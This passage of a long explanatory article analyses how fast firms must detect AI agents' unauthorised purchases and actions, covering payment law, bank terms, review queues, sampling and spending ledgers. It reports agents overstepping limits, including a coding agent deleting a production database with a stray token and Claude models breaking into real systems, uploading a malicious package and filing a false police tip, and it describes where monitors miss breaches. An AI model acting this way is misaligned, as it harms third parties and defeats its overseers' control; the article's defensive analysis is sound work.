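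Regulation E also sets deadlines for the bank, which typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary finding and 45 days to finish investigating, as *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) explains. A customer who reports a transfer on the last permitted day might therefore wait until about day 105 for a final answer.

Cloud customers depend largely on the provider's goodwill to reduce an unexpected bill. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* tells customers to contact support to appeal a charge. The operator in the DN42 case got 71% of the bill written off. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a Google Cloud customer who had left an AI training job running overnight, with no agent involved, reported a 75% cut, from £11,550 to £2,887.72. Two cases can't show what most customers get, and those who got no reduction may be less likely to report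 it. In both cases, the remaining bill was far more than the customer had meant to spend.

The European 14-day right to cancel doesn't cover hotel rooms or flights for fixed dates. It also excludes perishable food, so Fowler couldn't have used it to return his eggs. In the US, travellers who book directly with an airline at least a week before departure can normally cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. When an agent books the wrong week on Friday evening, the mistake is therefore free to fix if the user notices on Saturday morning but expensive by Monday.

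Reversing a payment doesn't necessarily end the contract, either. If our firm pays the first $1,500 for the server by card and successfully disputes the charge, the supplier can still claim the money under the lease, assuming the lease binds the firm.

### When overspending counts as authorised

Protection against unauthorised payments may not help a customer whose own agent spends too much. Suppose a woman gives an AI agent her online banking password and tells it to pay bills of up to $200, but it pays one for $900. She never agreed to that payment, but Regulation E may still treat it as authorised.

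The regulation makes an exception for payments by anyone to whom the customer has given her card or login. These count as authorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, this applies even when the person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave them. A law firm concludes in an analysis on Mondaq that the same holds for AI agents, so the bank wouldn't have to refund the $900.

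She could object that software isn't a person, but she would probably bear the loss whether a court treated the company running the agent as the relevant person or the agent as her own tool. Her best argument might be that she never gave the agent permission to make this kind of payment, but she would have no court decision on AI agents to rely on.

A credit card charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers an agent that ignored a private limit, because the merchant saw a valid card and an ordinary order. But Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. If a customer asks for a 55-inch television and the agent orders a 43-inch one, the shop delivers what the agent ordered, but the customer might still refuse to accept it.

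The merchant usually pays for a successful dispute of this kind. The law firm warns that some customers will claim a delivery problem when they just regret the purchase, and that merchants with too many disputes risk penalties or losing their payment processor. Protecting the customer can therefore shift the cost of an agent's mistake to a merchant that did nothing wrong.

Our firm has less protection than a consumer. State law on commercial payments lets a bank and a firm agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is generally bound by a payment order even if nobody there authorised it. An agent that holds the firm's login can pass the procedure, so the bank will usually have met its obligations.

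Under these rules, when a customer tells the bank matters as much as when they discover the payment. If the woman sees the $900 payment at 09:00 but doesn't tell the bank until 17:00, she may also have to cover any payments the agent sends in those eight hours. Changing the password would stop the agent sooner.

### Who agrees to pay for an agent's mistakes

Several US banks have written this allocation into their terms. National Law Review reports that under an updated JPMorgan Chase agreement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a customer who gives an AI agent access authorises everything it does. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi, PNC and Citizens also make customers responsible for outside agents, although Citi's customers take on no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

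Wells Fargo's terms, in force since November 24, come closest to penalizing late discovery. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did and show it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until the bank has been told, even if the agent exceeded its mandate. A spokesperson for the bank said that customers can withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. That is fair, but it doesn't settle what happens when a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

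The banks may not be able to enforce all of these terms. A contract can't waive a consumer's rights under the federal law on electronic transfers, and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* describes the legal position as unsettled. Citi's terms reportedly make customers liable even if someone hacks the AI tool. That seems harder to enforce than liability for the agent's own overspending, because the customer never gave the hacker their login. Bank of America is still developing rules for who pays when an agent makes an unintended payment, according to IBTimes UK.

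American Express, by contrast, promised in April 2026 to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with the company. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, argued that agents will improve and that customers who trust them will spend more on its network (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). The company also already has staff and procedures for disputed payments. Kiplinger calls it the only card provider to offer such protection, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still describes the protection as a future offering.

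The published terms apply to US credit cards and cover the full price plus reasonable extra charges. For a purchase to qualify, the agent must send American Express a record of what the customer agreed to buy, and the purchase must differ from that record. The customer must first try to return the item where possible, so claiming may be harder for someone who notices the mistake after the shop's return period ends. American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

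These conditions would exclude some of the failures described earlier. Fowler hadn't agreed to buy anything when Operator turned his search for eggs into a purchase, so there would have been no approved purchase to compare it with. The protection also wouldn't help much when an agent follows its instructions but chooses badly. The law firm on Mondaq describes a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the traveller one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. The purchase matches the instructions, so it probably isn't an "agent error" under the terms.

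The principal could also try to recover the loss from the company that provides the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If our firm pays $200 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $2,400 of its $18,000 loss under such a cap. It might also need the provider's logs to prove the claim.

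Hua and colleagues propose that providers deposit money and pay a fixed sum when an agent breaks a specific promise, such as never paying more than a set amount. Users would normally have 30 days after a session ends to file a claim. This would give them a new way to recover losses, but they would still have to notice the breach. The payout wouldn't grow with the delay, because each session can produce only one payment per promise, so a user whose agent ran up costs for a day would get the same amount as one who stopped it after ten minutes.

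### A gift that could not be taken back

Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet on February 20, 2026. The wallet contained $50,000, and he told the agent to turn this into $1 million, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, and the agent received 5% of the supply as a gift.

Two days later, a user on X claimed that his uncle had tetanus and asked for four SOL, the currency of the Solana network. The agent sent him all its tokens, more than 52 million, and posted that it had meant to send four dollars. Another user suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about four SOL, but misread a number and sent a thousand times as many. The amounts fit this explanation, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

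In terms of the formula, the whole loss was fixed and almost nothing could be recovered. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes the transfer as irreversible. The recipient sold the tokens. The agent had publicly announced its mistake almost at once, but even someone who read the post within a second could only have asked him to return them.

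The size of the loss is less clear. The tokens were worth about $250,000 by the agent's estimate and $441,000 according to the OECD entry, but the recipient got only about $40,000 because his own sale pushed the price down. Pash might have raised more by selling slowly, but he probably couldn't have sold them all at the quoted price. His loss may be closer to $40,000, and he had paid nothing for the tokens.

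The reports don't mention any limit on gifts, so it is hard to say whether the agent exceeded its authority. But the case shows that fast detection helps little when a payment is final. To prevent the loss, Pash would have needed a check before the transfer.

### The server lease after 10 minutes, 63 hours and 60 days

The server lease falls between these extremes. The table shows what the firm would owe, before counting any benefit it gets from the server. The last column covers the case where the agent keeps misreading its limit and signs another lease on the same terms every four weeks.

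| Noticed after | One lease, 48 hours to cancel | One lease, 72 hours to cancel | A new lease every four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 63 hours | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 or $0, as for one lease |
| 60 days | $18,000 | $18,000 | $54,000 |

By day 60, the firm may also have ratified the lease if someone with the power to approve it knew about it and said nothing.

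An agent that signs leases repeatedly has signed three by day 60, on days 0, 28 and 56. By then the cancellation period has ended for all three, including the one signed four days earlier. The loss averages about $27 an hour, but none of it occurs in the first 63 hours. Large contracts add losses in jumps, so an average rate can mislead a firm that wants to know what a particular weekend might cost.

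The firm can reduce its loss by using the server or letting someone else use it. Suppose it could rent the server out for $600 a month. If it noticed the commitment after 63 hours, too late to cancel, it could earn almost $7,200 over the year and limit its net loss to about $10,800. If it noticed after 60 days, it could earn $6,000 over the remaining ten months and would lose $12,000. This part of the loss grows gradually, by $600 for each month the server sits idle.

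The savings from faster detection therefore depend on the kind of cost. In the DN42 case, noticing 13 hours earlier would have saved about $3,500 at the average rate. If our firm moved its review from 63 hours to 50, it would save nothing under the 48-hour policy, because the deadline would already have passed. But moving it from 49 hours to 47 would save the full $18,000. A firm that can add only one review should schedule it shortly before an important deadline, with enough time left to write to the supplier.

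### Costs that are harder to put a number on

Delay can also make an unauthorized commitment harder to undo, because other people begin to rely on it. On Monday morning, the server supplier might still cancel the lease as a favour, even if the 48 hours have passed. Once it has begun to rely on the lease, it has good reason to refuse or to ask for a large fee.

The firm's own later decisions can have the same effect. Suppose its engineers find the new server in the inventory, assume someone approved it, move the customer database onto it and then cancel the old server. By day 60, giving up the lease would mean renting a replacement and moving the database again, perhaps with several hours of interruption. If that would cost $5,000, the firm might reasonably keep a lease it would have cancelled in the first week.

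Other agents can build on a breach faster than people do. A planning agent might read the lease in the firm's records, treat it as spare capacity and start three new projects on it. Even if none of those projects exceeds anyone's authority, the firm must decide what to do about all of them when it discovers the lease, and it may have no record of which ones depend on the server.

Some commitments seem to cost nothing until much later. *RAILS* (2026) gives the example of a legal agent that drafts a supply contract and waives an indemnity, the supplier's promise to cover certain losses. The firm signs the contract before anyone notices the waiver. Because the waiver brings no immediate bill, the firm may discover it only when a customer sues over a faulty part and the supplier no longer has to pay.

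The formula still works here if we use expected losses. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim that the indemnity would have covered. The missing clause then has an expected cost of $20,000 a year, even in years without a claim. If the firm notices early, it might persuade the supplier to restore the clause, but after a claim the supplier would have little reason to agree. These figures are invented, and a real firm would find its own hard to estimate.

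People outside the deal may also lose money. At Knight Capital, the unwanted trades made up more than 20% of the trading in 75 stocks and contributed to price changes of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Knight's $460 million loss doesn't include these effects on other investors or the money it agreed to pay to settle the charges. The settlement was $12 million, according to the SEC's press release (2013), or about what the faulty program lost in 70 seconds.

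The people on DN42 suffered much less, but they spent about a day dealing with an agent they hadn't invited. InfoQ reports that they banned it and adopted a rule that only real people can take part. That rule also applies to anyone who wants to use a well-behaved agent on the network.

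## How soon must a breach be detected?

A firm can work out in advance how quickly it must respond to a breach. It first needs to estimate its response time, which has four parts:

response time = time for a signal to appear + time to notice it + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

Detection time is measured from the first visible sign of the breach. In the server lease, that sign was the draft that reached the agent's log at 17:45 on Friday, 15 minutes before the agent accepted. A signal is whatever brings the sign to someone's attention, such as an alert, a bill or a call from the supplier.

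Suppose a program reads the log and texts the reviewer within a minute. She looks at her phone five minutes later, spends six minutes on the draft and takes one more to suspend the agent. Her response takes 13 minutes, so she prevents the lease with two minutes to spare. If she is at dinner and doesn't see the message for 40 minutes, her response takes 48 minutes. By then the lease is 33 minutes old, but she can still cancel it.

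Whether she is fast enough depends on two other periods. The lead time, from the first visible sign to the binding point, is 15 minutes here. The reversal window then lasts 48 or 72 hours, depending on the supplier.

- If the response time is shorter than the lead time, the firm can prevent the breach.
- If it is longer than the lead time but shorter than the lead time and the reversal window together, the firm can undo the breach.
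- If it is longer than both together, the firm can only contain further loss.

If the sign and the binding point coincide, the lead time is zero, and the firm need only compare its response time with the reversal window. To undo a deal, the firm must also get its cancellation to the supplier, so an email that sits in an outbox over the weekend may come too late.

Knowing which of the four parts takes longest shows where time can be saved. In the original version of the server lease, the reviewer needed more than 63 hours to notice the draft and ten minutes to do everything else, so a better stop button would have saved almost no time. At Knight Capital, staff noticed the problem quickly but spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. In the DN42 case, the operator waited about a day for a signal.

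The firm should also plan for a slow response, not a typical one. If the reviewer takes 13 minutes nine times out of ten and an hour the tenth time, she will be too late to stop one lease in ten.

### What a fast response can achieve

The table compares a firm that responds within 30 minutes with one that takes 36 hours, for instance because nobody works on Saturdays. For the negotiated contract, it assumes the forbidden term appears in the first draft.

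| What the agent does | Response in 30 minutes | Response in 36 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiates a contract for three days, then signs it | Prevent | Prevent |
| Orders goods with a 14-day right to cancel | Undo | Undo |
| Signs the server lease, with 48 hours to cancel | Undo | Undo |
| Books a flight with 24 hours to cancel | Undo | Contain |
| Rents cloud servers by the hour | Contain, after 30 minutes of charges | Contain, after 36 hours of charges |
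| Sends cryptocurrency | Contain | Contain |
| Permanently deletes data that has no backup | Contain | Contain |
| Tells a stranger the user's address | Contain | Contain |

In the last three rows, a faster response helps only if the agent would otherwise repeat the action or if the firm can limit the consequences. For example, someone whose agent has given the stranger their address can't undo the disclosure, but they can cancel the visit.

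For most purchases, the difference between 30 minutes and 36 hours doesn't affect the result. A firm whose agent only buys returnable office supplies could check its orders once a week. The flight is the exception in this table because its window closes before the slower firm responds.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The supplier often decides which row an action belongs in. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, learned this on Friday 24 April 2026, when a Cursor coding agent deleted its production database in about nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a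 single command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data.

Crane alerted two senior people at Railway within ten minutes. That was faster than almost any other response described so far, but the deletion had taken only about nine seconds. The agent's search for a token may have been an earlier warning sign. A program that blocked agents from using credentials found in unrelated files could have acted on it, but a person would probably have had too little time.

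More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their reservations.

Railway eventually recovered everything, so the permanent loss was much smaller than Crane feared. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, that Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters, but the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane had no way of knowing on Friday that the data could be recovered, and a firm planning its response should count only on a reversal window that the supplier has promised.

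Railway already offered such a window, of 48 hours, to anyone who deleted a volume by hand through its website. Deletion through its API, the interface that other programs use, was immediate. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had asked for a deleted volume back. An employee replied in the support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

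After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave API users the same 48 hours to reverse a deletion, a change it announced on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Under the new rule, Crane's ten-minute response would have left him almost 48 hours to undo the damage, even if the agent had made the same mistake just as quickly.

A firm may therefore gain more from a supplier with a longer cancellation period than from a faster reviewer. The firm should also check that the period applies to the way its agent places orders. Many confirmation screens and undo buttons are designed for people, and an agent that connects directly to the API may bypass them.

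### Activity logs and bills

When an agent starts a new server on AWS, the activity log, CloudTrail, records this within minutes. The cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data, according to InfoQ. AWS's budget alerts rely on that data, so they can arrive after the agent has spent the money.

Other signals also differ in how soon they appear and what they leave out:

| Signal | When it appears | What it can miss |
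| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's draft or recorded reasoning | Before the act, if the system saves it | Anything the agent does without writing it down first |
| Cloud activity log | Within minutes | Whether anyone authorised the server |
| Order confirmation | Usually soon after the order | Nothing about the order itself, but it may go to an inbox that only the agent reads |
| Cloud billing data and budget alerts | Up to 24 hours after the spending | Whatever the agent spends in the meantime |
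| Card charge | When the merchant charges the card | Commitments that haven't led to a payment yet |
| Complaint from an outsider | When the outsider notices and finds the right person to tell | Breaches that the outsider doesn't notice or doesn't mind |

The difference between the second and fourth rows can mean thousands of dollars in losses. Attackers with stolen keys cost the small agency in InfoQ's report $14,000 in a day, or at least $583 an hour. If the activity log had triggered an alert after five minutes, and someone had taken another 25 to see it and disable the keys, the bill at that rate would have been about $290. With billing data that is 24 hours late, the attackers could have spent the full $14,000 before any of it showed up. InfoQ notes that a spending alert for a single service can come sooner than one for the whole account.

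An early signal doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. The activity log might show five new servers, but a person or program still has to compare them with what the agent was allowed to rent. If the firm then suspends only the agent, the servers keep running and adding to the bill. The time for the stop to take effect should therefore include shutting them down.

Billing data wouldn't reveal the size of our firm's server lease even if it arrived instantly, because the $18,000 appears only in the draft and the contract. A firm that wants to catch commitments should therefore monitor its agent's agreements as well as its payments.

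### Months between breach and discovery

AI developers' own records show that detection can be slow even when the evidence already exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. The earliest incidents happened in April.

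Anthropic started looking for similar incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. The search took about a day, after up to three months in which nobody had looked. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them on July 27, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

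In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, long before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. But by then 15 systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials it took from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

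The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, dated from January. Nobody intervened in that run either, and it ended when the model used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The model had tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup kept it going. The preset limit on computing therefore contained the breach about seven months before anyone detected it.

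Similar delays have occurred outside hacking tests. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Detection took 72 days and reporting took another nine. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though it lasted 81 days.

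The tip did little harm, because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. A monitor that checked only for the listed actions might therefore not have flagged the tip. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the automated test after discovering what had happened. If the test ran until then, the model had more than two months to submit other forms.

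OpenAI's delay was shorter but still long for an active break-in. The blogger thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the model behind the Hugging Face attack was loose for more than a week before OpenAI noticed.

Late detection also delays any legal duty to report. Such duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that rarely searches its logs might meet a short reporting deadline and still tell the victims months after the incident.

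Most business purchases probably come to light sooner than this, because the supplier will send an invoice. But Anthropic could search its old transcripts, while a firm that keeps no record of what its agent did may have nothing to search.

### One reviewer and 30 cases an hour

One remedy is to have someone review the agent's actions as they happen, but the reviewer's response time depends heavily on her workload.

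Suppose a reviewer can handle 30 cases an hour, or one every two minutes on average. Cases arrive at random times, some take longer than others, and she deals with them in order. In the standard model of such a queue (M/M/1, in which the times between arrivals and the handling times both follow exponential distributions), the average time from a case's arrival to her decision is:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (cases she can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

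The last column of the table shows how often she would be too late for a decision due within 15 minutes, like the one on the draft lease:

| Cases per hour | Average wait plus handling | Cases that take over 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4 minutes | 2% |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 78% |

Going from 27 cases an hour to 29 adds about 7% to her work but triples the average time. If 30 or more arrive every hour, the backlog keeps growing. The exact figures depend on the model. If every case took exactly two minutes, the averages at 27 and 29 cases an hour would be about 11 and 31 minutes, still too long for many leases.

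At 29 cases an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average time from 60 minutes to less than three. Each reviewer would then be idle about half the time. Reviewers need some idle time to respond quickly, although a manager might see it as a waste.

Agents can also send cases in bursts. If several agents place 60 orders at once and one reviewer has to approve them all, the last order waits about two hours, even if nothing else arrives that day.

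Anthropic had a backlog of this kind in reviewing its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, by spring 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each one that the automated checks flagged, and unresolved problems accumulated. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. A firm could likewise pause its agents while it rebuilt its own review process, but it would lose their work during the pause.

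### Reading a random sample

A firm that can't review everything might read a random 5% of its agent's actions. If ten of all the agent's actions are breaches, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To raise this to 95%, the firm would have to read about 26% of all actions.

Even when sampling catches a breach, it misses most of the others. The firm would find one breach in 20 on average, so out of ten it would typically miss nine or all ten. If the agent committed one breach a day, it would take 20 days on average for one to appear in the sample. If that breach was an order with a 30-day return period, the firm could still cancel it, but not the ones it hadn't read.

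Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally used automated tools to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The three incidents it found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. Anthropic's post doesn't give the usual sample size, but a random 5% sample of those runs would have had about a one in four chance of including any of the six.

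Sampling is more useful for measuring how often an agent commits a breach. If an agent had committed 100, a 5% sample would almost certainly include at least one, and the firm could then decide whether to restrict the agent or check everything it does.

### When most alarms are false

The firm could instead have a program examine every action and send only the suspicious ones to the reviewer. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a breach. The program flags 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, which sounds quite accurate. Out of 100,000 actions:

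- 100 are breaches, and the program flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are allowed, and the program flags 1,998 of those.

The reviewer gets 2,093 alarms, of which about 4.5% are correct. At 30 an hour, she needs about 70 hours to review them and spends almost 67 of those hours on actions that were fine. She never sees the five breaches that the program missed.

Together with the queue, this limits how much activity one reviewer can supervise. About 1,290 actions an hour would produce 27 alarms, and about 1,390 would produce 29. So a modest increase in agent activity could raise the average response time from 20 minutes to an hour, even if the agents remained just as reliable.

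False alarms can also make the reviewer careless. If she dismissed every alarm without reading it, she would be right more than 95% of the time. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise, though it doesn't say that the number of false alarms caused the mistaken dismissals.

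For about half of its alarms to be right, the program in our example could wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of allowed actions, instead of 2%. That may be possible for a rule with a clear number, such as a $10,000 limit on a contract's total value. It will be much harder for a vague instruction, because even people may disagree about which actions broke it.

Another option is to let an AI system do the second round of review. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. At 30 an hour, one person would have needed about 150 working years to read those. Anthropic used Claude instead, which found the four known incidents again and no others that were similar or worse. (The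 other flagged transcripts weren't necessarily false alarms, since the first scan looked only for internet access and not for break-ins.)

An AI reviewer can greatly shorten the queue, but it can also miss things, as Anthropic's first search missed the January incident.

### Which actions can wait for review

Review after the fact can protect a firm from an unauthorized commitment if it covers every commitment of that kind and reliably finishes before the reversal window closes, including on weekends, holidays and busy afternoons. In the queue example with 27 cases an hour, a case takes 20 minutes on average, but one in 20 takes longer than an hour. That is fast enough for a server lease that can be cancelled within 48 hours, provided someone is on duty on Saturday. If a supplier allows only 30 minutes, the same reviewer would miss the deadline in more than one case out of five.

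Costs that build up by the hour need a different calculation, because the firm can't get back what it has already spent. It can set an hourly spending limit by dividing the loss it will accept by its slowest likely response time. If it can bear a loss of $500 and always responds within 30 minutes, it can let an agent spend up to $1,000 an hour without a prior check. If nobody checks for 63 hours, the limit is about $8 an hour. An agent that rented a $50-an-hour server at 18:00 on Friday would use up the $500 by 04:00 on Saturday.

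Actions that can't be undone need a check before they take effect, unless the firm can accept the loss. This applies to cryptocurrency transfers, most wire transfers, permanent deletions, contracts without a right to cancel and messages that reveal private information. It also applies to publishing software, since 15 systems installed Claude's package within an hour. A $5 cryptocurrency payment may not be worth checking, but a thousand of them could be, so the firm would still need to limit the total.

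The number of actions in this group depends partly on how the firm sets up the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can stop or undo depends on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. If our firm's agent had to wait for approval after drafting a contract, the lead time would last until someone answered. The lease could then sit unsigned all weekend, and the Monday review would be early enough to prevent the signing.

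Anthropic has made a similar change in its hacking tests. A program now checks what the model is about to do. If it detects an attempt to escape the test environment or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person has time to read the alert because the action hasn't happened.

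## Which controls act soon enough, and where do they fail?

The program that now guards Anthropic's hacking tests is a hard limit. It acts before the model's action takes effect, so it doesn't depend on a person being available. Firms can put similar limits on a purchasing agent. An approval gate acts a little later, because the agent has to stop and wait for someone. Records that the seller can check become useful once the order reaches the seller, and most holds and escrow arrangements begin only after that.

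A firm has less say over the later controls. It can limit spending on its agent's card today, but it can't keep a contract open for three days unless the supplier agrees. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds more generally that the further an agent operates from its own organisation, the more controlling it depends on shared rules and public infrastructure.

### Giving the agent less to spend with

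The simplest hard limit is a small balance. A prepaid card with $500 on it can't pay a $900 bill, whatever the model concludes about the bill. A firm can also block expensive resources. The agent in the DN42 case rented five large servers because its operator's account allowed it to. If the account had allowed only one small server, the agent would have had to use that or request more.

Narrow credentials work the same way, but the limits must apply to every credential the agent can reach, not just those the firm gave it. The Cursor agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it found in an unrelated file.

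*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that software should check an agent's authority at each call to an outside system, instead of relying on a broad credential that the agent received at the start. This principle is well established in computer security, but few of the documented systems in the review apply it from end to end. The two main gaps it identifies are in enforcing authority at the moment of the call and in limiting the combined effect of individually permitted actions.

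A ban on a type of action also requires software that can recognise the type. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a language model to classify, from each tool's description, whether the tool can spend, send, delete and so on. In a simulation where users banned one category at a time, the program let through 14% of the tools in the banned category and blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%. The test set was deliberately difficult, but Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A spending cap on a card avoids this problem because the card company doesn't need to know what kind of tool the agent is using.

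But a cap doesn't block unwanted purchases that fall below it. Fowler's $31 eggs would have passed any sensible limit. A cap on payments would also have allowed the server lease, since the first payment was only $1,500.

### A shared spending ledger

To catch the lease, the firm needs a ledger that counts commitments, and every agent must go through it before it orders anything. For each order, the ledger follows four steps:

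1. **Count the whole obligation.** Add up every payment the firm would owe until the first date it could leave without a penalty, plus tax, delivery, installation and support. The figures should come from the contract, not from the agent's summary.
2. **Check and reserve in one indivisible step.** Add the order to everything the firm has already committed or reserved. If the total is within the limit, set the money aside. If not, refuse. The ledger finishes this step for one order before it starts on the next.
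3. **Check authority again at signing.** Just before the agent accepts, confirm that its permission is still valid, the terms are the same and the total still fits the current limit.
4. **Commit or release.** If the supplier confirms the deal, turn the reservation into a commitment. If the deal falls through, release the money.

With a limit of $10,000, the second step gives these results for the three sub-agents and, on a separate day, for the server lease:

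| Order | Already committed or reserved | Total with this order | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sub-agent, $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 | Reserved |
| Second sub-agent, $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | Reserved |
| Third sub-agent, $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | Refused |
| Server lease, 12 × $1,500 | $0 | $18,000 | Refused |

The ledger takes the three orders one at a time, even if they arrive in the same millisecond, so $8,000 is already set aside when it reaches the third. Khan's experiment supports this part of the design, since his agents never overspent when they shared a properly locked counter.

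The ledger also stops the agent from splitting the lease into two six-month leases at $9,000 each. The first would pass, but the second would bring the total to $18,000. If the supplier let the firm leave without a penalty after three months, the ledger would count only $4,500 and approve the lease. A person or program would then have to cancel before the three months ended or reserve money for the rest of the lease.

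The third step deals with stale authority. If an agent reserves $15,000 under a $20,000 limit and the firm then lowers the limit to $10,000, the ledger blocks the commitment at signing. This check has to count other agents' reservations too. Suppose two orders of $4,000 are waiting when the firm lowers the limit to $6,000. If the ledger compared each order only with the new limit, both would pass and the firm would spend $8,000. If it counts both reservations, it blocks both orders, and the firm can then release one reservation and retry the other order.

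The fourth step is difficult when the supplier's website crashes after the agent has clicked "accept", because the firm can't tell whether it has a contract. The ledger should keep the money reserved until someone finds out. If the money is released sooner, the agent may order again.

Some commitments have no fixed total. For a cloud server at $50 an hour, the ledger could reserve $500, as long as a program shuts the server down after ten hours. The ledger would miss commitments that have no price, such as a waived indemnity, and any deal the agent can close without it, such as the sponsorship that Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to by text message. It therefore works best when it holds the card details and signing keys and the agent has no access to them. For deals by text or email, the firm would have to control what the agent can send.

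### The rule for stockbrokers

US stockbrokers already have to do something similar. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, a broker with access to an exchange must check orders automatically before they reach the market. Some checks compare the total value of the orders with a preset credit or capital threshold. Others look for duplicates and for single orders with an implausible price or size. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

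The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital, which had a limit on the account but didn't enforce it. The rule was meant to prevent exactly that, so it is a good model for a ledger. But the case shows that a legal duty to enforce a limit doesn't guarantee that a firm will do so.

Brokers have an advantage over our firm because a share order already states its price and quantity as numbers, while the cost of a lease may depend on a renewal clause on page nine. The hardest step in keeping a purchasing agent's ledger is therefore probably the first, finding the cost in the contract, and a firm that uses a language model for this must expect occasional mistakes.

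### What an approval request has to show

An approval gate delays the point at which a commitment becomes binding until someone responds, but it prevents an unauthorized commitment only if that person can tell from the information on the screen that it is unauthorized.

For the server lease, a request that reads "Approve $1,500 to the server supplier?" would be accurate but nearly useless. The reviewer needs to see that the firm would owe $18,000 over 12 months, that this is $8,000 above the agent's limit, and when the right to cancel ends. She also needs the supplier's name and the instruction that led to the order. Her approval should cover only those terms, so the agent must ask again if the price rises to $1,700 a month.

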